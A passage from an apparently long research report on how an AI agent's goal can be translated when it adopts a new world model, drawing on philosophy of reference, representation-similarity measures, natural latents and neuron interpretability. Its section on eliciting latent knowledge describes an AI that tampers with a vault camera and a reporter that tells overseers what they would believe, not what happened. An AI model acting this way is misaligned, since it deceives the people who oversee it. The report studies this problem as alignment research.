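Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell's view. If our theory doesn't specify which relations it is about, we do know only how many things there are. But if it describes a definite structure and leaves open only which things occupy its positions, we know a great deal. The corridor shows the same contrast. If we allow relabellings that change which locations are one step apart, only the list of values stays the same, but if we require them to preserve those adjacencies, an end remains different from a middle.

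Votsis defends Russell against the charge of triviality. We know from arithmetic that 133 and 123 make 256, but someone who counts two piles of objects and gets 256 has still learned something about the objects. Similarly, an agent that learns a corridor's layout by walking through it makes a discovery, even though a mathematician could have written down the layout without observing the corridor. This seems right about knowledge, but it doesn't help with goals, because the agent's discovery is the same whichever end of the corridor we call the right end, and so doesn't determine where the value belongs.

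### Why wide networks all look alike

Researchers who compare neural networks have faced a similar problem. Suppose we run a network on n examples and record the activity of p neurons in one layer as a matrix X with n rows and p columns. Multiplying X by an invertible matrix A mixes the neurons without losing information. If the next layer undoes the mixing, the network gives the same outputs. It therefore seems reasonable to want a similarity score s that ignores all such mixing.

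Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that a score of this kind fails when the layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. Suppose s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A, and let X and Y be two representations of the same size, each with n linearly independent rows. Then

s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for every Z. For the proof, add rows to X and Y until both are square and invertible, and call the results X⁺ and Y⁺. Let A be the inverse of X⁺ multiplied by Y⁺. Then X⁺A = Y⁺, and the first n rows of this equation give XA = Y. The score ignores A, so it must be the same for X and Y.

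For example, suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0) and a dog as (0, 1), while another represents the cat as (5, 1) and the dog as (5, 2). Only the second network responds to the two animals in nearly the same way, but an invertible matrix turns one pair of vectors into the other, so the score can't distinguish the networks. This can happen in practice because some networks have layers with more neurons than the training data has examples.

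Kornblith and colleagues responded by choosing a smaller group, which contains rotations and changes of overall scale. They justified this choice by how networks learn. Rotating a layer's activity doesn't affect training if the random starting weights favour no direction, but stretching it more in some directions than in others does. Networks trained from different starting points also tend to share the directions in which their activity varies most, and a score unaffected by such stretching would not capture this similarity.

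The smaller group is easy to enlarge by accident. Rotations and separate rescalings of each neuron together generate every invertible linear map, though each looks harmless on its own. If the group includes both, the theorem applies again.

Their preferred score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how similarly a network responds to each pair of examples and then compares these patterns between the two networks. In its simplest form it is

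CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where each column of X and Y has an average of zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each network can have its own neurons and its own rotation, so the score is separately invariant in that respect. But both networks must process the same examples, so that a given row of X and the same row of Y describe the same picture. The list of examples provides the common set that step 2 demands.

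Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design to translate English into German. For each of the 12 sublayers in one network, they used several scores to find the corresponding sublayer in another. CKA picked the right sublayer 78.6 per cent of the time just before an operation that rescales each neuron separately, and 95.6 per cent of the time just after it. Two scores that ignore all invertible linear maps were right 85.3 and 87.8 per cent of the time at both points. At another point in the sublayer, CKA was right 73.6 per cent of the time and the better of these two scores 95.2 per cent. CKA, which ignores a smaller group of maps, was therefore better in one place and worse in another. The researchers could tell only because the networks' shared design showed which sublayers corresponded.

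### Comparing spaces that share no points

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance, named after two mathematicians, does not need even a shared list of examples. It compares two spaces using only the distances inside each. Let D(s, s′) be the number of steps between two locations in one corridor and D′(t, t′) the number of steps between two locations in another. A matching π specifies how much of each location s goes with each location t. The squared distance between the corridors is

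min over π of Σ (D(s, s′) − D′(t, t′))² · π(s, t) · π(s′, t′)

with the sum running over all pairs of locations on both sides. If s goes with t and s′ goes with t′, the two pairs should be the same number of steps apart, and the formula penalises any difference. To compare goals as well, we can add a penalty for matching locations with different values:

Σ (U(s) − U′(t))² · π(s, t)

Suppose the old and new world models are both copies of the four-location corridor, with weight 1/4 on each location, and the old goal favours location 4. If the new goal favours location 3, we can match each location with itself. Two of the four values then disagree, which gives a penalty of 0.5. We can also match old location 4 with new location 3 and old location 3 with new location 4. The values then agree but the distances don't, and the penalty is again 0.5. No other matching gives a lower penalty. If the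 new goal instead favours location 1, reversing the whole corridor preserves every distance and every value, so the penalty is zero even though the goal has moved further.

This is the same problem as in the reflected corridor, and it affects every space with a symmetry. The formula also assumes that steps are the same length in both corridors and that both goals use the same scale of values. If a new model divides each location in two, the distances double and the score rises, although the corridor has not changed.

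More generally, we can make any distance separately invariant by taking its lowest value under the allowed relabellings. But this is another search for the best-fitting translation, and it is more lenient than de Blanc's because the new goal influences which translation fits best. The result is the loss under the translation most favourable to the new goal. If the correct translation is among those allowed, the true loss is at least this large, so a score above zero means that something was lost. Something may still have been lost if the score is zero.

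### Davidson's comparison with temperature scales

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that choosing between interpretations of a speaker is often no more troubling than choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives his example of "Rome is a city in Italy". One interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to Rome. Another takes it to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome and shifts "is a city in Italy" by the same distance, so the sentence is true under both interpretations.

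Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes another example from Davidson, about how much someone values three alternatives. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture this, Davidson says, so do −17, −2 and +13. The second set is the first multiplied by 15, minus 32, and a utility function can be rescaled in the same way. Pietroski stresses that having two correct scales does not make temperature unreal. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, and both numbers describe the same fact. By analogy, there could be a fact about the content of a goal even if many descriptions fit it equally well.

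The analogy with temperature scales fits the case of Rome, where the name and the predicate change together. Changing the scale never changes which of two rooms is warmer, but in the corridor, the choice between the right-end reading and the fourth-location reading changes where the agent goes, so the analogy does not fit there.

Davidson also applied the comparison to cases where the truth of a sentence depends on the interpretation. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We can take the person to mean green by "blue", or to mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. Davidson held that either interpretation works if we keep to it, and *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) concludes that this kind of indeterminacy has a counterpart in measurement. But if that person asks an agent for a blue stone, an emerald fulfils the request on one interpretation and a sapphire on the other.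 The agent has to choose a stone even if both interpretations explain everything the person has said equally well.

### When one old term becomes two

The word "mass" in physics is an example of an old term with two good translations. A body has one mass in Newton's mechanics, but in Einstein's the word could stand for rest mass, which is the same for every observer, or relativistic mass, which grows with speed. The philosopher Hartry Field discussed the case in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, "mass" as Newtonians used it partially referred to both quantities but did not definitely refer to either.

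If m is the rest mass and v the speed, the relativistic mass is

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 0.6 of light speed, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so M is 1.25 times m. Now suppose an agent that believes Newton's mechanics has the goal of keeping a probe's mass at or below 1.1 tonnes. The probe's rest mass is 1 tonne and it is travelling at 0.6 of light speed. When the agent adopts Einstein's mechanics, it finds that it has kept the limit if "mass" meant rest mass and broken it if "mass" meant relativistic mass. Below about 0.4 of light speed, the probe is within the limit on either reading.

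We could therefore report a range of losses instead of a single number. Fine proposed in *Vagueness Truth Logic* that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every way of making it completely precise. We could likewise say that a goal has lost at least a certain amount if it has lost at least that much under every admissible translation map. The range runs from the smallest loss under any admissible map to the largest. If every map gives the same loss, the range is a single number.

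The width of the range depends on which maps we allow. In the five-location corridor, let the loss be the number of locations where the new goal differs from the translated old goal. The table shows the range for all maps, for maps that send each new location to a single old location and use every old location, and for only the two maps behind the two readings.

| New goal | Any map | Maps that use every old location | The two readings' maps only |
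|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Fourth location | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Left end | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 | 2 |
| Indifference | 0 to 5 | 1 to 2 | 1 |

If any map is allowed, the range is useless, because every goal in the table could have lost nothing or everything. If the maps must use every old location, at least one new location is worth 1 in the translated goal, so an indifferent agent has certainly lost something. If only the two readings' maps are allowed, we can also be sure that the goal of standing at the left end is wrong at two locations.

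Choosing the goal with the smallest upper limit would be a mistake. In the last two columns, that rule ranks indifference above both readings, although either reading might be exactly right and indifference cannot be. Comparing goals one map at a time shows more than a table of separate ranges does. On either of the two maps, one reading has lost nothing and the other has lost 2, so on every admissible map exactly one reading is faithful, though we cannot say which.

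Someone still has to decide which maps are admissible, and work on scientific terms offers a possible rule. *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* (Rivat, 2025) asks what Galileo's word "heaviness" could refer to, given that later physicists have explained falling bodies by a force between masses, by the curvature of space-time and by particles called gravitons. Rivat proposes that we accept a referent only if we can specify it within the range of conditions where the old theory was accurate. We could similarly require a translated goal to agree with the old one wherever the old model worked well. This rule would prevent an agent from translating "mass" as electric charge, but it would still allow both rest mass and relativistic mass, because they are almost equal at the speeds where Newton's mechanics is accurate.

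We also can't calculate the range in advance. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field notes that future physicists may find distinctions that we miss, so our own terms may be indeterminate in ways we don't yet know. Stephen Leeds agrees that earlier theories contain indeterminate terms but denies that our own do, because he thinks our word "mass" simply refers to mass. On either view, designers who write a goal today can't list the translations that a future model will make possible.

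### Agreeing on the group

The best defence of invariance is that people who disagree about a translation may still agree on which re-descriptions are harmless. Two engineers might disagree about whether the agent belongs at the right end or at the charging socket. Both will accept that numbering the locations from the right or multiplying every utility by ten changes nothing. They may also agree that a translation should use every old location. They can then both reject total indifference without settling their dispute. Researchers who compare reward functions agree even more firmly, because they derived potential shaping and the other harmless changes from one stated requirement, that the ranking of policies stays the same.

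Even if the engineers agree on which relabellings of each corridor are harmless, they still don't know which new location corresponds to old location 4. If the loss only has to stay the same when both corridors are relabelled together, they still need a map between the corridors. If it has to stay the same when each is relabelled separately, it misses every change that the agreed relabellings can produce. Agreeing on the relabellings also doesn't determine how to measure distance. The number of locations with different values and the number of steps between targets both stay the same when we renumber the corridor from the right, but they rank bad translations differently.

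People also disagree about which changes the group should include. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making neural networks forget, justifies its use of CKA by proving that rotations do not affect it, and calls this property critical because separately trained networks often differ only by a rotation. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) objects that shuffling an image's pixels is also a kind of rotation, so it leaves CKA unchanged even though it destroys the image's spatial structure. It also points out that the group of rotations excludes some changes that may do no harm, such as discarding irrelevant coordinates.

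For goals, a disagreement about the group often restates the original disagreement. Reflecting the corridor does no harm if the agent was meant to stand against a wall, but it ruins the goal if the agent was meant to stand by a socket near one of the walls. The engineers therefore need to know what the goal was for before deciding whether the reflection belongs in the group.

Even when the group of re-descriptions is undisputed, the quantity it leaves unchanged can be the wrong one for the goal. Physicists agree on how to convert measurements between observers who move at different speeds. Rest mass is the same for all these observers and relativistic mass is not, so rest mass is the one that meets the invariance criterion. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* discusses a letter in which Einstein said that it was not proper to speak of relativistic mass. Suppose, though, that the designers limited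 the probe's mass to protect a space station from a collision at a known speed. The damage depends on the probe's momentum, which is its relativistic mass multiplied by its speed. At 0.6 of light speed, the momentum is 25 per cent higher than rest mass multiplied by speed, and an agent that checked only rest mass would let the probe through.

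## Are some concepts guaranteed to carry over between world models?

Designers would not have to choose a set of harmless re-descriptions if every accurate world model had to include certain concepts. If temperature were one of them, for example, a goal about temperature would have a counterpart in any new accurate model. Designers could then use these concepts as the reference ontology without consulting anyone's goals. On this reply, a comparison still needs a translation map, as in step 3 of the argument, but the world determines the map.

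### Real divisions in nature

The philosopher David Armstrong held that only some predicates pick out genuine properties, while others merely lump things together. On this view, "rainy" may mark a real division in nature and Miller's "minnesotan" an artificial one, in which case we should count errors using the ordinary vocabulary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong left it to science, not philosophy, to identify the genuine properties, and took the basic terms of our best fundamental physics as our best guess. David Lewis defended a related view, on which properties can be more or less natural. He thought that when several meanings fit everything speakers say, naturalness helps decide which is correct. That would favour rabbits over attached rabbit parts as the meaning of Quine's "gavagai".

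Critics object that we could not tell which properties are the real ones. Suppose we learn only that it is raining. In the ordinary vocabulary, "cold, rainy, windy" must then be closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", because it has one fewer error whatever the temperature and wind are. But in Miller's vocabulary, it may not be. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the first description has three errors in his vocabulary and the second has two.

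The encyclopedia's answer is that the world may also contain evidence about which properties are real, such as whether they enter into genuine causal relations. Rain wets the ground in hot weather and in cold, but minnesotan weather brings rain only when it is hot. Such evidence need not be conclusive. Recall the two candidate goals for the weather machine, one with one error in the ordinary vocabulary and three in Miller's, the other with three and one. If p is the probability that the ordinary vocabulary is the real one, the expected numbers of errors are

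first goal: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 3 = 3 − 2p
second goal: p · 3 + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 + 2p

The first goal has the smaller expected loss whenever p is above 0.5. At p = 0.8, its expected loss is 1.4, compared with 2.6 for the second goal.

This answers the objection, but Armstrong's standard depends on physics, and an agent in an ontological crisis may have just replaced its physics. Its best guess about which properties are real then changes along with its model. Naturalness also gives no reason to prefer one reading of the corridor over the other, because being next to a wall and being three steps from a wall both seem to be legitimate physical properties.

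### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell replace the question of which concepts are real with a question about probability. Suppose an old model and a new one both predict two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, and the two models' probabilities match for every combination of values. Each model uses its own latent variable to explain what X₁ and X₂ have in common, Λ₀ in the old model and Λ₁ in the new one. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Λ₁ is guaranteed to determine Λ₀, whatever the new model looks like. If it does, there is a function φ with Λ₀ = φ(Λ₁), which is the kind of translation map that a goal about Λ₀ needs.

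The answer depends on two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the latent variable, the observables are independent, so P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).
- Redundancy: each observable alone determines the latent variable, so λ = f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it both mediates between observations and is redundant across them. The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from another. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its photograph, because any patch shows the colour.

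Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either of two portions of the gas that are some distance apart, so temperature is redundant. Once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing about the molecules in one portion from the detailed state of those in the other, so temperature is also a mediator.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Intuitively, the mediator carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and a redundant variable is part of that information. To prove the exact case, let M be a mediator and R a redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, so if they could vary, learning one would reveal the other and they would not be independent.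 R therefore has a single value for each value of M, which means that M determines R.

It follows that if Λ₀ is a natural latent, every new model whose latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂ contains enough information to recover Λ₀. Conversely, if Λ₀ is a mediator and can be recovered from every such model, then it is a natural latent. A new model can have X₁ itself as its latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, so X₁ must determine Λ₀. X₂ must determine Λ₀ for the same reason. These two requirements together are redundancy, which is the other condition a mediator must meet to be a natural latent.

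The proof also shows how to construct the map. The map translates a state of the new latent variable by applying f₁ to any value of X₁ that the new model allows in that state, since all such values give the same answer. De Blanc's agent could use this method for its goal about the temperature of a region. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about two portions of the region and explains what they share, the model determines the temperature.

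### How much uncertainty remains

Few real variables meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove an approximate version, which measures the remaining uncertainty as entropy. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and anything we already know has an entropy of zero.

One worked example uses a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians almost always agree unless the bias is close to one half. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, which is the redundancy error. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The theorem's limit is the mediation error plus twice the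 redundancy error, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. A more careful version of the proof halves this to 0.058.

A variable's remaining entropy limits how badly a goal is translated, because the best guess about the variable is wrong with probability at most half that entropy in bits. Suppose a goal gives 1 to "mostly heads" and 0 to "mostly tails", and a new model describes the coin by its bias. If 0.12 bits of entropy remain about which label applies, the agent guesses wrongly at most 6 per cent of the time, so the translated values are off by at most 0.06 on average. The actual error rate is about 1.3 per cent.

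The median carries over because it is redundant, even though it isn't a natural latent. It isn't a natural latent because someone who knows only that most flips were heads can still learn from the first batch how biased the coin is, and use this to predict the second batch. So a goal can have a guaranteed translation without being about a natural latent, if its variable is redundant and the new model's latent variable mediates.

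A goal about a variable that is not redundant has no such guarantee. Suppose a museum's agent has to preserve an original painting, and a copy exists that no test can distinguish from it. Neither half of a canvas shows whether the painting is the original. A new model can predict everything the old one did without recording which painting is the original, and the agent could not then restate its goal. A particular new model might record it, but the designers could not count on that.

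The guarantee is also weak for rare situations. If a variable is 1 in one case out of 1,000 and 0 in all others, its entropy is only about 0.011 bits before the agent observes anything. A limit of 0.12 bits would therefore hold even if the new model had no information about the variable. An average over all situations can hide the loss of the one the goal was about, as with the map that predicted best.

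### When the predictions change

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that both models make exactly the same predictions about the chosen observables. An agent usually changes its model because the old one made a wrong prediction.

The corridor shows what can happen. Suppose the agent has two instruments, a camera that detects the right-hand wall and a counter that records the number of steps from the left end. In the old model, either instrument alone determines whether the agent is at location 4, so the goal's variable is redundant. In the new corridor, the instruments disagree:

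| Location in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the camera detect the right-hand wall? | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Does the counter show three steps? | no | no | no | yes | no |

The camera's row matches the right-end reading, and the counter's row matches the fourth-location reading. The old model ruled out a wall at four steps, so the two models disagree in exactly the cases the designers need to settle, and the theorem does not apply.

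Wentworth and Lorell allow the two models to disagree about other observables, as long as they agree about X₁ and X₂. An agent could therefore look for a pair of observables whose relationship is the same in both models. If it has two cameras, each one alone still shows whether the agent is next to the right-hand wall, so that variable is redundant in both models and the recipe gives the right-end reading. If it has two counters, "three steps from the left end" is the redundant variable and the recipe gives the fourth-location reading. The theorem is correct in both cases, but the designers have to decide which pair of instruments the goal was about, and that decision now serves as the reference ontology.

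*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post from the same line of research, argues that concepts can fail to carry over when the two models' predictions are only approximately the same. Suppose the old model treats a tank of gas as a single space, while the new one gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden partition with gas at a different temperature on each side. At first, the two models make almost the same predictions. But ten bits of evidence for the partition would multiply its odds by about 1,000, making it about as likely as not. If the partition exists, there is no longer a single temperature that could be measured on either side. A goal of keeping the tank at 20 degrees could then refer to the left side, the right side or their average.

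Designers can guard against changes they can imagine. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers several models mixed together with different weights. If a latent variable stays natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural in each model. The post's example is a weighted average of models that predict share prices, one of which outputs random numbers. Giving that model more weight would reveal that it ignores market conditions. Giving more weight to the partition would similarly show that it is risky to state a goal in terms of the tank's temperature. The test covers only the alternatives on the designers' list, and the model that causes an ontological crisis may not be on it.

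### Choosing the observables

Even when predictions agree, the result depends on how we divide the world into observables. A single roll of a die gives little information about the die's bias, so the bias is far from redundant across individual rolls. If we group the same rolls into two batches of 500, both batches give nearly the same estimate of the bias, which makes it an approximate natural latent across the batches.

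Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some feature that we can determine from either observable alone explains everything they have in common. Suppose rain on Monday makes rain on Tuesday more likely but not certain. Monday's weather doesn't determine anything about Tuesday's, so they share no such feature. One forecaster may explain the connection by air pressure and another by wind direction, and there is no guarantee that we can work out the pressure from the wind direction.

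Other divisions give too many natural latents. In a forum comment, Adragna points out that a collection of dogs shares the features of dogs in general, but every smaller group may share further features, such as having three legs and grey fur. Twenty dogs form over a million groups, and each might have its own natural latent. Someone has to choose the observables. That choice removes the ambiguity, because any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other.

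The choice of observables can also settle cases that the old goal left open. Suppose the designers identify diamond by hardness and by how it bends light. A diamond made of carbon-14 gives nearly the same readings as an ordinary one, so the agent should count it as diamond. If they use hardness and density instead, the stone's hardness still matches, but its density is about a sixth too high.

Wentworth and Lorell usually picture observables as parts of the world separated in space or time. This is a sensible default for many goals, because anything that shows up in many distant places is likely to matter in any good model. This suggests stating goals in terms of things that several independent instruments can detect. The charging socket would have been a better target than location 4 if the agent could have seen the socket and measured its voltage.

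### Do separately trained networks share concepts?

The theorem gives conditions under which a concept must carry over, but concepts might also carry over without that guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell think this happens often. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already identified most of the candidate meanings. Engineers can also merge or graft parts of different neural networks with some success. Wentworth and Lorell also cite Huh and colleagues (2024), whose work suggests that modern networks largely converge on common representations.

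*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect some convergence in language models. It assumes that a fixed set of hidden concepts generates the text. It then proves that a network trained to predict the next word represents a text x approximately as

f(x) ≈ A · ℓ(x) + b

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text, A is a matrix that mixes them and b is a constant. Two conditions must hold: the possible next words must be varied enough, and the text must leave almost no doubt about the concepts. If two networks meet these conditions for the same concepts, and neither matrix loses information, a linear map turns one network's representations into the other's.

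Allowing only linear maps would leave a much smaller set than allowing unrestricted maps, which can match any network to any algorithm. But the theorem assumes that the text comes from one fixed set of concepts, and the reply we are testing was supposed to show that such a set exists. A linear map can also mix concepts, so a match between two representations up to a linear map does not identify the concepts inside them.

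Some experimental evidence suggests that networks organise concepts in similar ways. *Signal in the Noise* studied interference between seemingly unrelated features inside language models. It took interference patterns shared by two small models and used them to influence larger Llama and Gemma models, with predictable effects. This supports convergence, but the shared patterns were counterintuitive, and networks may share such oddities because they have similar designs or learn from similar text. Agreement between networks is therefore not in itself evidence that a concept marks a real division in nature.

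### Favoured concepts inside one network

Researchers have had trouble agreeing on which concepts even a single network contains. For several years, many assumed that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, and trained a second model to separate these into "features". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that different teams mapping the same AI this way reported different results.

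In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are a better place to look. A network usually applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so we cannot freely rotate or mix neurons without changing what the network computes. This makes the neurons a favoured basis, a set of coordinates singled out by the network's design. If each neuron also had a single clear meaning, we could read the network's ontology directly.

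Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that, in a related model, short written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a given passage with 95 per cent accuracy when the alternative was random text.

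Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" in two questions that have little else in common, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers of the network.

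These results make networks look much more readable than most researchers believed, but the headline figure depends on what counts as one concept, as Cammarata acknowledges. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The article also describes a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers long thought it mixed two concepts, but Cammarata thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, which also appears in fox faces and some flames. If so, the neuron has one meaning, but that meaning wouldn't help anyone state a goal about cats.

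Two networks can each have a favoured basis without sharing one, because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. We can swap two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. To match neurons across networks, we again have to show both networks the same inputs, which act as the common observables.

The neurons may also divide the world differently. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions, but was replaced by several neurons for specific kinds in the larger ones. If a goal is defined by the small network's car neuron, no single neuron in the large network can take its place. Someone has to decide whether a borderline vehicle that the old neuron responded to weakly, such as a golf cart, still counts.

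Matching concepts is easier when one network was made by fine-tuning the other, which means training it further. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired earlier, so designers who update an agent this way can compare each neuron with its earlier version. Agents trained from scratch have no earlier version to compare, but designers could define their goals using only neurons that recur across models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* looked for such neurons in five models trained from different random starting points, on the view that features common to several models are likely to be more fundamental.

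Even recurring neurons can respond differently from each other in a different world. Suppose two agents learn the four-location corridor separately. One develops a neuron that fires next to the right-hand wall, and the other develops one that fires three steps from the left end. Both neurons fire at location 4 throughout training, so any comparison based on that experience will match them perfectly. In the five-location corridor, the first fires at location 5 and the second at location 4.

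## Can human judges say what was lost?

Two neurons can fire together throughout training and then fire differently in a longer corridor, and nothing inside either network shows which of them the goal was about. The programmer who wrote the goal may know immediately. Since people gave the agent its goal, perhaps they should also decide whether a translation keeps it. This reply contradicts step 5 of the argument. If judges can recognise a faithful translation, nobody needs a measure to find one, and their verdicts can serve as the standard for a measure. De Blanc relied on such a judgement when checking the computed map against intuition.

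### What a judge may be doing

A judge who approves a translation may be reporting what they meant, extending a concept to a case they had never considered, or accepting a change that has already happened.

The programmer who says that the agent belongs beside the charging socket is reporting what they intended when they wrote the goal. The report could be mistaken, since people misremember their reasons. But if it is correct, an agent that heads for the right end has lost the goal, whatever anyone thinks of the result.

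Programmers who had never heard of neutrons cannot say whether they meant to count carbon-14 diamonds. They can decide now, perhaps because the stones look the same, but that decision extends the goal. An agent that had earlier decided the other way would conflict with what they now want, but it would not have lost any part of the old goal.

Suppose the agent goes to the right end, although the programmer meant it to go to the socket. A month later, the programmer is happy to leave it there after noticing that it no longer blocks a doorway. If asked how much of the goal was lost, the programmer may answer "nothing that matters". Yet the intended goal and the one the agent follows give different values to two of the five locations. The programmer has approved a new goal, and people can approve a change no matter how much of the old goal was lost.

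Only a report of what someone meant measures the loss in a goal that was already fixed. Designers can keep later events from influencing such reports by collecting them early, for example as a note that reads "beside the socket", written on the day the programmer set the goal.

There may be good reasons to leave the other decisions to people too. *Constituting What Counts* proposes that humans should fix which lasting things a scene contains, while AI systems infer the events and processes those things take part in. It bases this division on accountability and does not claim that machines are incapable of doing the humans' task. Accountability is a reason to let the programmers decide about carbon-14, but their right to decide is not evidence of what the old goal contained.

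Even an accurate report is in the judge's own words, so if the new model has no variable for sockets, someone still has to work out which part of the model corresponds to a socket.

### Asking a model questions in human terms

One could try to train the model to answer in human terms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond.

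A trained predictor takes the camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in its internal state to predict the video correctly, even though the video doesn't show it. The designers add a reporter, a second output that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond in the vault?". They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

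Two different reporters can pass this training. The direct translator finds the variables in the predictor's model that correspond to the human concept. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video and computes what a person who saw them would believe.

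| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the diamond | yes | yes |
| An open theft | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A theft after undetectable tampering | the diamond | no | yes |

People can label the quiet day and the open theft, and both reporters match those labels. When the labels contain errors, the simulator fits them better because it reproduces the errors. If people mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, a perfect direct translator matches 990 labels and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000. In this report's terms, the direct translator is a translation map φ from the model's states to the judge's. A measure of loss that counted disagreements with the judges would be higher for φ than for the simulator, which translates none of the hidden state.

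Christiano and colleagues looked for labels that would distinguish a truthful reporter from one that simulates a human onlooker. A person who operates the vault can plan a theft that an onlooker would miss, and then label it correctly. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that simulates an onlooker who checks only a few of the others gives the wrong answer, but a reporter that simulates an onlooker who checks all hundred gives the right one. The labels therefore don't rule out this second reporter, which will still fail when the vault's actions exploit physics that nobody knows.

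The judges could learn that physics, or even adopt the predictor's whole model. But in the worst case, the model that predicts best has no variables for diamonds or robbers. Judges who adopted it could describe the video but could not say whether the diamond was safe, so they would face the same crisis as the agent.

The designers could instead choose between reporters by their structure. A simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. But the translator can become more complex as the predictor's model grows, while the simulator does not, so for a large enough model the penalty favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about a penalty on computing time, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has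 already done. That penalty would require training cases hard enough for the time saved to matter.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest that people who found the true correspondence might see that it was obviously right, and their understanding would "click into place". This is the reply under discussion, applied to a very large model. It does not satisfy Christiano and colleagues, because they want to describe how people would recognise a correct correspondence in any model they might face. They also restrict the problem to plain questions with unambiguous answers, so a complete solution would reveal that a diamond had been stolen but would not settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts as a diamond.

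### Can a method extend our concepts indefinitely?

One argument concludes that a method for turning people's labels on easy cases into a reporter we could trust on harder ones would need information about our values that nobody had given it.

The argument takes a yes-or-no question and a set of cases in which it has a true answer. People can label an easy part of this set without error. The method has to meet two requirements:

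- Safety: its reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no, though it may answer no when the true answer is yes.
- Helpfulness: its reporter correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy part.

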